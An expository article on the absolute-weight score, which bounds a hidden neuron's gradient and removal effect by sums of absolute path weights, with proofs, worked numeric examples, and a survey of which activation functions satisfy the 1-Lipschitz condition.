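# Bounding a neuron's influence on a network's output with products of absolute weights

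## Hidden units, influence and the absolute-weight score

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output by passing them through layers of units, or neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. A *hidden unit* is a unit in a layer between the input and the output. Hidden units vary widely in how much they affect the network's output. Engineers delete those with little effect to make a network smaller, and researchers studying what a network has learned start with the most influential ones.

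The *absolute-weight score* measures a hidden unit's importance using only the network's weights, while most other measures require running the network on data. Replacing every weight above a hidden layer with its absolute value and multiplying the resulting matrices together gives one score for each unit in that layer. If the activation functions satisfy a mild condition, the score is an upper bound on the output's rate of change with respect to the unit, whatever the input.

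### A network and its gradients

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use a feedforward network with $L$ hidden layers and a single output. Written out unit by unit, its equations are

$$\mathbf{h}^{(0)}=\mathbf{x},\qquad h_j^{(\ell)}=\phi\Big(b_j^{(\ell)}+\sum_i W_{j,i}^{(\ell)}\,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\Big)\ \text{ for } \ell=1,\dots,L,\qquad y=b^y+\sum_i w_i^y\,h_i^{(L)}.$$

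Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the *activation* of unit $i$ in layer $\ell$, the number that the unit passes to the next layer. The weight matrix $\mathbf{W}^{(\ell)}$ has a row for each unit in layer $\ell$ and a column for each unit in the layer below, and its entry $W_{j,i}^{(\ell)}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ up to unit $j$. In a fully connected network, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The bias vector $\mathbf{b}^{(\ell)}$ holds the constants added to the units' weighted sums, and the *activation function* $\phi$ acts on each entry of the result separately. A common choice is the ReLU, $\phi(a)=\max(0,a)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU unit is "on" when its sum, including the bias, is positive and "off" when it is negative. The output $y$ is a weighted sum of the last hidden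 layer's activations, with weights $\mathbf{w}^y$, plus a bias, and has no activation function.

Consider a ReLU network with two hidden layers of two units each, and with these weights above the first hidden layer:

$$\mathbf{W}^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{w}^y=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column of $\mathbf{W}^{(2)}$ contains the weights, 1 and 2, from unit 1 of the first hidden layer to the two units in the next layer. A *path* is a chain of connections from a unit to the output through one unit in each layer in between, and its *path weight* is the product of the weights along it. Unit 1 has two paths, with path weights $1\times 2=2$ and $2\times(-1)=-2$.

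The *gradient* of the output with respect to a hidden unit, $\partial y/\partial h_i^{(\ell)}$, is the rate at which $y$ changes when $h_i^{(\ell)}$ changes slightly and the other units in its layer stay fixed. If both second-layer units are on and unit 1 in the layer below rises by 0.01, the sums feeding the second-layer units rise by 0.01 and 0.02. The output changes by $2\times 0.01-1\times 0.02=0$, so the gradient is 0. If the input leaves only the first second-layer unit on, only the path of weight 2 contributes, and the gradient is 2. If only the second is on, the gradient is −2. The weights are the same in all three cases, but the gradient varies because the input determines which units are on.

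### Lipschitz constants

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest number $C$ such that the output changes by at most $C$ times the change in the input:

$$|f(\mathbf{u})-f(\mathbf{v})|\le C\,\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|\quad\text{for all }\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}.$$

A function is 1-Lipschitz if this holds with $C=1$, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz because it leaves the distance between two positive numbers unchanged, sends two negative numbers to 0, and brings a positive and a negative number closer together. For an activation function, being 1-Lipschitz means having a slope between −1 and 1 wherever the slope exists.

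In their systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the standard result that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex domain equals the supremum of the gradient's length. The reason is that the output's change along a straight line from $\mathbf{u}$ to $\mathbf{v}$ is the slope accumulated along the way, so it cannot exceed the steepest slope times the distance.

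The output $y$ is $C$-Lipschitz with respect to a single hidden activation $h_i^{(\ell)}$ if changing that activation by $t$, with the other units in the layer held fixed, changes $y$ by at most $C|t|$. This must hold for all values of the other units, including combinations that no input produces, so $C$ can be larger than real inputs require. For the same reason, the inequality still holds when someone forces a unit to 0, a state the network might never reach on its own.

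An upper bound on such a constant is useful because computing the constant exactly can be intractable. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant from input to output lies below a given number is NP-hard, even for a network of two weight matrices with a ReLU layer between them. No algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every such network unless P equals NP. Virmaux and Scaman add that upper bounds are more valuable here than other approximations because they guarantee that the output's variation stays small.

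### Three things "influence" can mean

A hidden unit's influence can mean its *local sensitivity*, which is the size of the gradient at one input, or its *worst-case sensitivity*, which is the largest size the gradient reaches over all inputs. It can also mean the unit's *contribution*, which is how much the output or the network's error changes when the unit is removed, in practice by setting its activation to 0.

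A unit's local sensitivity, worst-case sensitivity and contribution can differ widely. Take a unit with activation $h$ whose only route to the output is $y=1-\max(0,1-h)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $h$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of this shape to show what gradients miss. At $h=2$ the local sensitivity is 0 because the function is flat there, but removing the unit drops the output from 1 to 0, so its contribution is 1. The worst-case sensitivity is also 1. If $h$ instead never exceeds 0.01 on any input the network meets, the local sensitivity is 1 at every positive value $h$ takes and the worst-case sensitivity is still 1, but the contribution is never more than 0.01.

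The right measure depends on the use. Ancona and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make a similar distinction for input features. Measures of the response to tiny changes are useful for finding how to alter the input to get a desired change in the output, while measures of marginal effect against a baseline are, they argue, what people usually want from an explanation. The preference for contribution is older for hidden units. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, a paper from the late 1980s on trimming networks, define a unit's relevance as the training error without the unit minus the training error with it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, propose *conductance*, which measures how much of the credit that an attribution method gives to the inputs for a prediction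 flows through a given hidden unit. Computing either relevance or conductance requires data.

The absolute-weight score bounds the output's worst-case sensitivity to a hidden unit. Combined with the size of the unit's activation, it also bounds the unit's contribution. Removing unit $i$ changes its activation from $h_i^{(\ell)}$ to 0, so the output changes by at most the score times $|h_i^{(\ell)}|$. The score contains no information about $|h_i^{(\ell)}|$, which depends on the data.

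### The score

Tsang and colleagues call the score the "aggregated weight" and define it for all units of layer $\ell$ at once:

$$\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)}=|\mathbf{w}^y|^\top\,|\mathbf{W}^{(L)}|\,|\mathbf{W}^{(L-1)}|\cdots|\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}|.$$

The bars replace every entry by its absolute value. Reading from the right, $|\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}|$ holds the strengths of the connections that leave layer $\ell$, each further matrix carries those strengths up by one layer, and $|\mathbf{w}^y|$ weighs the last hidden layer by its connections to the output. The result has $p_\ell$ entries, where $p_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$, and entry $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is the score of unit $i$. Multiplying the matrices out gives

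$$z_i^{(\ell)}=\sum_{j_{\ell+1},\dots,j_L}\left|w^y_{j_L}\right|\left|W^{(L)}_{j_L,j_{L-1}}\right|\cdots\left|W^{(\ell+1)}_{j_{\ell+1},i}\right|,$$

with one term for each path from the unit to the output. The score is therefore the sum of the absolute path weights. Biases, activation functions and data appear nowhere in it, and neither do the weights that lead into the unit from below.

Nobody has to list the paths. The scores of the last hidden layer are just the absolute output weights, $\mathbf{z}^{(L)}=|\mathbf{w}^y|$, and each lower layer follows from the one above it:

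$$z_i^{(\ell)}=\sum_j \left|W^{(\ell+1)}_{j,i}\right|\,z_j^{(\ell+1)}.$$

In the two-by-two example, the second-layer units have scores 2 and 1. Unit 1 of the first layer then scores $1\times 2+2\times 1=4$, and unit 2 scores $3\times 2+0.5\times 1=6.5$. Compared with calculating each path separately, this method reduces the computation by an amount that grows quickly with network size. For their main experiments, Tsang and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. Each unit in the first of those layers has $100\times 60\times 20=120{,}000$ paths to the output, and the whole layer has 16.8 million. One backward pass computes the scores of every hidden unit with 21,200 multiplications.

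Taking absolute values makes the score an upper bound. Without them, unit 1's two path weights would cancel and its score would be $2-2=0$, even though the gradient can be 2. With them, its score is 4, which is a valid bound but twice as large as necessary.

### Where the score came from

The idea began with Garson in 1991 and Goh in 1995, who used the absolute values of a trained network's weights to rank input features by their estimated effect on the output. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) explains that products of weights along a path improve on the input layer's weights alone, because a large input-layer weight has little effect on the output if the weights after it are small.

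A rival version from Olden and colleagues (2004) keeps the signs, multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) writes this method as the same layer-by-layer recursion without the absolute values. The signed sum is the exact gradient the network would have if every activation function had slope 1, but it does not bound influence. Even so, Greenwell and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, report that Olden's method outperformed Garson's in various simulations. That comparison concerns inputs, and Garson's procedure also includes a normalising step, so it does not test the absolute-weight score directly. It still suggests that the version with a guarantee may not give the better ranking.

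Tsang and colleagues, who credit Garson and Goh, applied the product to hidden units instead of inputs. They wanted to detect feature interactions, which are joint effects of several inputs, and needed to measure how much each hidden unit passes on to the output. They proved that the output is $z_i^{(\ell)}$-Lipschitz with respect to $h_i^{(\ell)}$ when $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz. In the same year, Yu, Li and colleagues arrived at the same product of absolute weight matrices in *NISP* (2017) while looking for units to prune. Their recursion starts from importance ratings of the units in the layer just before classification, whereas Tsang and colleagues start from the output weights.

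*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) uses the same product as part of a score for single connections. For a plain fully connected network, that score has three factors: the absolute weight of the connection, the sum of absolute path weights from the inputs to the connection, and the sum of absolute path weights from the connection to the outputs. With a single output, the last factor equals the absolute-weight score of the unit that the connection feeds.

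### From a ceiling to a ranking

Tsang and colleagues justify using the score as a measure of influence by arguing that gradients commonly serve as measures of importance, so a bound on the gradient's size "approximates how important the variable can be". The bound limits a unit's possible influence, and its actual influence may be much smaller. A unit with a bound of 10 may have a gradient whose size never exceeds 0.1, while a unit with a bound of 5 may have one that comes close to 5.

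Mozer and Smolensky had already listed reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may have little impact. The effects of its connections may cancel. The units above may be near saturation, where their activation functions are almost flat. Connections further up may be small. The unit's activity may also be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it. The absolute-weight score accounts for small connections further up because it includes their weights in the product. It does not account for the other difficulties. Its terms cannot cancel because it uses absolute values, it treats every slope as if it were 1, and it ignores the unit's activity. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* raises a related objection to weight-based measures in deep networks, that a neuron's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance once the neuron is inactive.

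In one experiment, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output on a task that input A alone was enough to solve; input C had a correlation of only 0.2 with the right answer. Over 100 runs, the average weight to the hidden unit was 3.15 from A and 0.83 from C. With a single hidden unit, the absolute-weight scores of the inputs are proportional to the sizes of these weights, so A would score roughly four times as high as C. But removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing C raised it by 0.06, a ratio of about 90. The score therefore ranks the two inputs correctly but greatly overstates C's relative importance. This is a toy network, and the comparison is between inputs rather than hidden units, but the theorem does not rule out the same error for hidden units.

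A loose bound can still rank units correctly. If the score were 1,000 times the worst-case sensitivity of every unit in a layer, it would sort them perfectly by sensitivity. The ranking can go wrong when the *looseness*, the ratio of the bound to the exact quantity, differs from unit to unit. If the user cares about contribution, it can also go wrong when some units are far more active than others. The proof that the score is an upper bound doesn't rule out either problem. Whether units with larger bounds have more influence is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the network and on the kind of influence the user has in mind.

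## Proof that the score bounds the gradient

Lemma 3 of Tsang and colleagues shows that, when the activation function $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz, the absolute-weight score $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is an upper bound on the output's Lipschitz constant with respect to $h_i^{(\ell)}$. Tsang and colleagues prove this by bounding the network's derivative. Yu and colleagues prove their version by comparing two runs of the network, without taking a derivative, and it leads directly to a bound on the effect of removing a unit.

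A small ReLU network with three hidden layers of two units each will supply numbers for both proofs. Its weights above the first hidden layer are

$$\mathbf{W}^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{W}^{(3)}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{w}^y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix},$$

and all biases above that layer are 0. The third-layer units have scores 1 and 2, the absolute output weights. The second-layer scores are $2\times1+1\times2=4$ and $1\times1+3\times2=7$. In the first layer, unit 1 scores $1\times4+1\times7=11$ and unit 2 scores $0.5\times4+2\times7=16$.

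### The gradient as a sum over paths

Assume for now that $\phi$ has a slope everywhere. Let $a_k^{(m)}$ be the sum, including the bias, that enters unit $k$ of layer $m$, and let $d_k^{(m)}=\phi'(a_k^{(m)})$ be the slope of the activation function at that sum. If unit $j$ in the layer below rises by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, the sum rises by $W_{k,j}^{(m)}\varepsilon$ and the activation changes by $d_k^{(m)}$ times as much. Therefore

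$$\frac{\partial h_k^{(m)}}{\partial h_j^{(m-1)}}=d_k^{(m)}\,W_{k,j}^{(m)}.$$

For the whole layer, these derivatives form the matrix $\mathbf{D}^{(m)}\mathbf{W}^{(m)}$, where $\mathbf{D}^{(m)}$ is a diagonal matrix with the layer's slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}=(\mathbf{w}^y)^\top\,\mathbf{D}^{(L)}\mathbf{W}^{(L)}\cdots\mathbf{D}^{(\ell+2)}\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+2)}\,\mathbf{D}^{(\ell+1)}\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}_{:,i}.$$

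The last factor is column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}$, which holds the weights leaving unit $i$. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) write the gradient from input to output as the same kind of product and note that only the diagonal matrices depend on the input. The proof therefore only has to bound the slopes.

Multiplying the matrices out gives

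$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}=\sum_{j_{\ell+1},\dots,j_L} w^y_{j_L}\,d^{(L)}_{j_L}\,W^{(L)}_{j_L,j_{L-1}}\,d^{(L-1)}_{j_{L-1}}\cdots d^{(\ell+1)}_{j_{\ell+1}}\,W^{(\ell+1)}_{j_{\ell+1},i}.$$

Each choice of indices picks one unit per layer, which is a path. Its term is the path weight times the slopes of the units along the way. Unit 1 of the first layer has four paths:

| Unit in layer 2 | Unit in layer 3 | Weights along the path | Path weight |
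|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1\times2\times1$ | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | $1\times1\times(-2)$ | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | $(-1)\times(-1)\times1$ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | $(-1)\times3\times(-2)$ | 6 |

Suppose an input gives both first-layer units an activation of 1. The sums entering the second layer are 1.5 and 1, and those entering the third are 2 and 4.5. Every ReLU above the first layer is therefore on, with slope 1, and each first-layer unit's gradient is the sum of its path weights. This is $2-2+1+6=7$ for unit 1 and $1-1-2-12=-14$ for unit 2. If one of these ReLUs were off, its slope would be 0 and the paths through it would add nothing to the gradient.

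### From the path sum to the score

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms. Applying this triangle inequality to the path formula, and writing each term as its weights times its slopes, gives

$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\right|\le\sum_{j_{\ell+1},\dots,j_L}\Big(\left|w^y_{j_L}\right|\left|W^{(L)}_{j_L,j_{L-1}}\right|\cdots\left|W^{(\ell+1)}_{j_{\ell+1},i}\right|\Big)\Big(\left|d^{(L)}_{j_L}\right|\cdots\left|d^{(\ell+1)}_{j_{\ell+1}}\right|\Big).$$

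A differentiable 1-Lipschitz function has slopes between −1 and 1, so the second bracket is at most 1 for every path. Replacing it with 1 cannot lower the total, since every factor is now nonnegative. This leaves the sum of absolute path weights.

This sum folds back into the product of absolute weight matrices that defines the score, so

$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\right|\le z_i^{(\ell)}.$$

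For unit 1 the sum is $2+2+1+6=11$, as the recursion gave. The argument does not depend on the values of the activations, so the bound holds for every setting of the layer. Since the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope, this proves the lemma for differentiable activation functions.

### The corner of the ReLU

The ReLU is not differentiable at 0, so neither the one-layer derivative nor the chain rule applies when a unit's sum is exactly 0. Tsang and colleagues handle this by replacing the ReLU with a sequence of differentiable 1-Lipschitz functions that converges to it, and they treat the differentiable case as sufficient.

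They do not name a sequence, but the softplus functions will do:

$$\phi_\beta(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta a}\right).$$

The slope of $\phi_\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 everywhere, and $\phi_\beta$ never differs from the ReLU by more than $(\ln 2)/\beta$. Networks with the same weights and biases have the same scores for every $\beta$, because the score depends only on weights. For two fixed values of $h_i^{(\ell)}$ that differ by $t$, the two outputs of each smooth network differ by at most $z_i^{(\ell)}|t|$. As $\beta$ grows, these outputs converge to those of the ReLU network, so the ReLU network's outputs also differ by at most $z_i^{(\ell)}|t|$.

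The result concerns finite changes and doesn't assign the ReLU network a gradient at its corners. Wherever the gradient exists, it is a limit of ratios of the change in $y$ to the change in $h_i^{(\ell)}$. Each ratio has absolute value at most $z_i^{(\ell)}$, so the gradient does too. The network is Lipschitz, so it has a gradient at almost every point by Rademacher's theorem, which Pintore and Després cite.

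Software still has to return some number at a corner. Pintore and Després give the standard choice, which is to set the ReLU's slope at 0 to 0. The reported gradient can then be wrong. For example, $\max(0,h)-\max(0,-h)$ equals $h$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the chain rule gives 0 at $h=0$ under this convention. The reported gradient still never exceeds the score, because the proof only needs each slope in the formula to lie between −1 and 1.

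### A proof without derivatives

Yu and colleagues start from two sets of activations for layer $\ell$, say $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and follow the difference upwards. For one unit $k$ in the next layer,

$$\Big|\phi\Big(b_k+\sum_j W_{k,j}u_j\Big)-\phi\Big(b_k+\sum_j W_{k,j}v_j\Big)\Big|\le\Big|\sum_j W_{k,j}(u_j-v_j)\Big|\le\sum_j|W_{k,j}|\,|u_j-v_j|.$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of a 1-Lipschitz function, and the bias cancels in the subtraction. The second is the triangle inequality. Together they bound each absolute difference in layer $\ell+1$ by the corresponding entry of $|\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}|\,|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}|$.

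The same step applies to the layer after that. Multiplying both sides of an entry-by-entry inequality by a matrix with no negative entries preserves it, so the bounds chain together. At the output, which has no activation function,

$$|y(\mathbf{u})-y(\mathbf{v})|\le|\mathbf{w}^y|^\top\,|\mathbf{W}^{(L)}|\cdots|\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}|\,|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}|=\sum_i z_i^{(\ell)}\,|u_i-v_i|.$$

Lemma 3 is the case of this inequality where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ differ in a single entry. It also holds when any number of units change at once, and the ReLU needs no special treatment because the inequality contains no slopes. Yu and colleagues state the inequality for a whole layer of final responses and give each layer's activation function its own Lipschitz constant. The product of these constants multiplies the right-hand side, which has no effect when the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz.

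The two proofs are closely related. A lemma in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) expresses the difference between two outputs of an activation layer as a diagonal matrix times the difference between the corresponding inputs. Each diagonal entry is a difference quotient, the change in a unit's activation divided by the change in its sum. For a 1-Lipschitz activation function, this quotient lies between −1 and 1. Replacing the slopes in the first proof with these quotients gives an exact path formula for finite changes.

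In the example network, take both first-layer activations at 1 and lower unit 1 to 0. The second-layer sums move from 1.5 and 1 to 0.5 and 2, staying positive, so both quotients there are 1. In the third layer, the first unit's sum falls from 2 to −1 while its activation falls from 2 to 0, a quotient of 2/3. The second unit's quotient is 1. Weighting the four paths accordingly gives

$$2\times\tfrac23-2+1\times\tfrac23+6=6,$$

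and the output does fall by 6, from −7 to −13. The gradient of 7 would have predicted a fall of 7.

### The effect of removing a unit

The removal bound follows directly from the finite-change inequality. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the layer's actual activations and $\mathbf{v}$ the same list with entry $i$ set to 0. All the other differences vanish, which leaves

$$|y-y_{\text{without }i}|\le z_i^{(\ell)}\,|h_i^{(\ell)}|.$$

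Removing a set of units from the same layer changes the output by at most the sum of their individual bounds. Yu and colleagues derive the corresponding inequality for their final responses, sum it over a dataset, and base a pruning rule on the result.

The table gives the exact effects of removal in the example network at two sets of first-layer activations. The output is −7 in the first case and 0 in the second.

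| Activations of units 1 and 2 | Unit removed | Gradient | Size of the change in output | Bound $z_i\lvert h_i\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −14 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 33 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

In the third row, unit 2 of the second layer is off, and the two remaining paths from unit 1 have weights 2 and −2, so the gradient for unit 1 is 0. Removing unit 1 switches that second-layer unit on, and the output drops to −13. A bound on this change computed only from the gradient at that input would be 0. The removal bound is valid because the score counts every path, including those that are off at that input.

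El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, prove the same inequality for a different purpose. They study hardware in which each neuron is a physical component that can fail and output 0. They show that if each unit of a layer fails with probability $p$, the expected error is at most $p$ times the product of the absolute weight matrices and absolute activations. For activations 3 and 1, this bound is $p(33+16)=49p$. If the units fail independently, the exact expected error is $13p(1-p)$, because the output changes only when unit 1 fails and the other unit does not. They call such estimates pessimistic and approximate the average case instead, which requires extra assumptions about the network's smoothness and width.

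*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) gives an earlier bound that uses only each layer's number of working units and largest absolute weight. For one failed first-layer unit with activation $h$ in the example network, the same multiplication gives $(2\times2)\times(2\times3)\times2\times|h|=48|h|$, compared with $11|h|$ or $16|h|$ from the scores. This earlier bound is also the same for every unit in a layer, so it cannot rank them.

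The sum of a layer's scores bounds the effect of changing the whole layer. If no first-layer activation in the example changes by more than $\delta$, the output changes by at most $(11+16)\delta=27\delta$. The sum of the input layer's scores is the network's *1-path-norm*, which *Hidden Synergy* (2024) defines as the sum of absolute path weights over every path from input to output. The usual alternative is the *layer-norm product*, which multiplies one number per weight matrix. In the example, these numbers are the largest row sum of absolute weights in each hidden matrix and the sum of the absolute output weights, so the product is $3\times4\times3=36$. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) proves for one hidden layer that the 1-path-norm never exceeds the layer-norm product, and Pintore and Després prove it for any depth.

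### When the bound is exact

The first proof can lose precision in two steps. The triangle inequality is an equality only if all the nonzero terms have the same sign. Replacing the slopes with 1 leaves the bound unchanged only if every slope on every path of nonzero weight has size 1. The ReLU's slopes are 0 and 1, so the gradient has the same size as the score exactly when some input turns on every unit on the paths of nonzero weight and those path weights all have the same sign. If such an input exists, the score equals the output's worst-case sensitivity to the unit. The two are also equal if the gradient's size comes arbitrarily close to the score without reaching it.

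If a network has no negative weights above the unit, taking absolute values changes nothing, so the score is the ordinary product of the weight matrices. At an input that turns on all the ReLUs above the unit, the gradient is the same product and therefore equals the score.

The gradient can equal the score even when some weights are negative, because two negative weights on one path multiply to a positive number. In the example network, if the weight from unit 1 of the second layer to unit 2 of the third changes from 1 to −1, only one path from first-layer unit 1 is affected. That path's weight changes from −2 to 2, so the unit's path weights become 2, 2, 1 and 6. With both first-layer activations at 1, all the units above are still on, so the gradient is 11 and the bound is exact. The bound is loose for first-layer unit 2, whose path weights are now 1, 1, −2 and −12, because its gradient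 is −12 while its score is still 16.

Activation functions that also have slopes of −1, such as the absolute value, can give some opposing paths the same sign by reversing the sign of a unit's contribution. But this reverses every path through that unit, so it may make other paths oppose each other. With the original weights, the best choice of slopes between −1 and 1 raises unit 1's gradient from 7 to 9, which is still below 11.

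El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe their bound as tight, meaning that some combination of network, input and failures reaches it. The conditions for reaching it include contributions that share a sign, failed units that send the largest possible value, and connections that have the maximum weight. Tightness means that no smaller bound based on the same quantities would hold for every network, but the bound may still be loose for a particular trained network.

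### What the lemma leaves open

The score gives no lower bound on influence. In the example network, the second unit of the second layer is off whenever unit 1's activation is more than twice unit 2's. The remaining paths then cancel, so the output is 0 and both first-layer units have gradient 0, despite their scores of 11 and 16. The score also doesn't give a typical value, because the average gradient depends on the dataset. Both units would have an average gradient of 0 on a dataset whose inputs all meet this condition, but the averages could be close to 7 and −14 on another dataset, with the same scores.

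The lemma also doesn't guarantee that scores rank units in the order of their true gradients. For example, suppose the weights are the original ones, the activations are 3 and 1, and the bias of the second third-layer unit is −5. That unit turns off, and the gradients become 2 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2. Unit 2 still has the higher score because the scores don't depend on biases. The effects of removing units can also rank them in the opposite order to their scores. With the biases back at 0 and the same activations, removing unit 1 changes the output by 13, and removing unit 2 has no effect.

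A lower bound from data can sometimes show which of two hidden units has the greater worst-case sensitivity. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) evaluates networks on a finite sample to bound their Lipschitz constants from below. The same method works for a hidden unit because the size of its gradient at any one input cannot exceed its worst-case sensitivity. In the example network with zero biases, unit 2's gradient reaches a size of 14 when both activations are 1, while unit 1's can never exceed its score of 11. Unit 2 therefore has the greater worst-case sensitivity. This comparison took one run of the network, but a measured gradient of 10 would not have been enough, because it is below unit 1's score.

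## Which activation functions meet the condition

Lemma 3 requires a 1-Lipschitz activation function, one whose slopes lie between −1 and 1. The condition applies only to the layers above the unit, because $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is already the output of the unit's own activation function. A unit in the last hidden layer has no activation function between it and the output, so its gradient is exactly its output weight in any network.

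Tsang and colleagues mainly study ReLU networks, but many other functions meet the condition. In the table, $a$ is the sum entering a unit, including the bias, and $C$ is the function's Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues list most of these constants, and *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives the numbers for SELU.

| Function | Formula | Slope range | Where it is steepest | $C$ |
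|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $a$ | 1 | everywhere | 1 |
| ReLU | $\max(0,a)$ | 0 or 1 | all $a>0$ | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, $0<\alpha<1$ | $\max(\alpha a,a)$ | $\alpha$ or 1 | all $a>0$ | 1 |
| ELU, $0<\alpha\le1$ | $a$ if $a>0$, otherwise $\alpha(e^a-1)$ | 0 to 1 | all $a>0$ | 1 |
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^a)$ | 0 to 1 | approaches 1 as $a$ grows | 1 |
| Tanh | $\tanh a$ | 0 to 1 | only $a=0$ | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-a})$ | 0 to 1/4 | only $a=0$ | 1/4 |
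| Sine | $\sin a$ | −1 to 1 | multiples of $\pi$ | 1 |
| SiLU (Swish) | $a/(1+e^{-a})$ | −0.10 to 1.10 | $a\approx2.40$ | 1.10 |
| GELU | $a\,\Phi(a)$ | −0.129 to 1.129 | $a=\sqrt2$ | 1.129 |
| SELU | $1.0507a$ if $a>0$, otherwise $1.7581(e^a-1)$ | 0 to 1.758 | just below $a=0$ | 1.758 |
| Squared ReLU | $\max(0,a)^2$ | 0 upwards, no limit | nowhere | none |

The first eight functions meet the condition. Whether leaky ReLU and ELU do depends on $\alpha$, because each has Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ exceeds 1. In a PReLU network, the slope for negative sums is learned during training, so anyone applying the lemma has to check the trained values.

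Sine is the only one of the eight with negative slopes. Pintore and Després assume slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes sine, but the proof of the lemma uses only the absolute value of each slope, so the score is valid for sine too. It is also valid for sigmoid, whose slopes are well below the proof's upper limit.

### Correcting the score for other constants

If every activation function above layer $\ell$ has constant $C$, each slope in the path formula has size at most $C$. A path from layer $\ell$ to the output passes through $L-\ell$ activation functions, so

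$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\right|\le C^{\,L-\ell}\,z_i^{(\ell)}.$$

If the layers have different constants, their product replaces $C^{L-\ell}$, as in the inequality that Yu and colleagues prove.

For sigmoid, the correction makes the bound smaller. Three sigmoid layers above a unit multiply its score by $(1/4)^3=1/64$, so a unit with a score of 64 has a gradient of at most 1. Virmaux and Scaman gave sigmoid a constant of 1, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4. Using 1, as the plain score does, still gives a valid bound but makes it 4 times larger for each sigmoid layer.

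The factor of 4 also appears when the same function is written as a tanh network. Since $1/(1+e^{-a})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(a/2)$, a sigmoid unit is equivalent to a tanh unit with half the incoming weights, half the outgoing weights and adjusted biases. Rewriting every layer above the unit this way leaves the output unchanged and divides the plain score by 4 for each layer, so the plain score of the tanh version equals the corrected score of the sigmoid version.

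The correction multiplies all the scores in a layer by the same number, so it does not change the order of units within that layer. Yu and colleagues can therefore move the constants into an overall factor and ignore them when they choose which units to prune. The correction can change the order of units in different layers. In a sigmoid network, a unit with a score of 10 and three layers above it has a corrected score of about 0.16. It then ranks below a last-layer unit with a score of 1, which needs no correction.

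If units in the same layer have different constants, as they can in a PReLU network, the constants have to go inside the recursion:

$$z_i^{(\ell)}=\sum_j \left|W_{j,i}^{(\ell+1)}\right|\,C_j^{(\ell+1)}\,z_j^{(\ell+1)}.$$

This version can change the order within a layer, since a unit that feeds mostly into steep units gains more than its neighbours.

### Saturation

A constant of 1 limits how large the slope can be, but the slope is often much smaller. The slope of tanh is $1-\tanh^2 a$, which is 1 at $a=0$, 0.42 at 1, 0.07 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. Tanh is therefore almost flat, or saturated, at large sums, whereas an active ReLU has slope 1 whether its sum is 2 or 200. If all the units in three tanh layers have sums of size 2, the slopes along each path multiply to about 0.00035. The gradient is then at most 1/2,800 of the score, even if no paths cancel.

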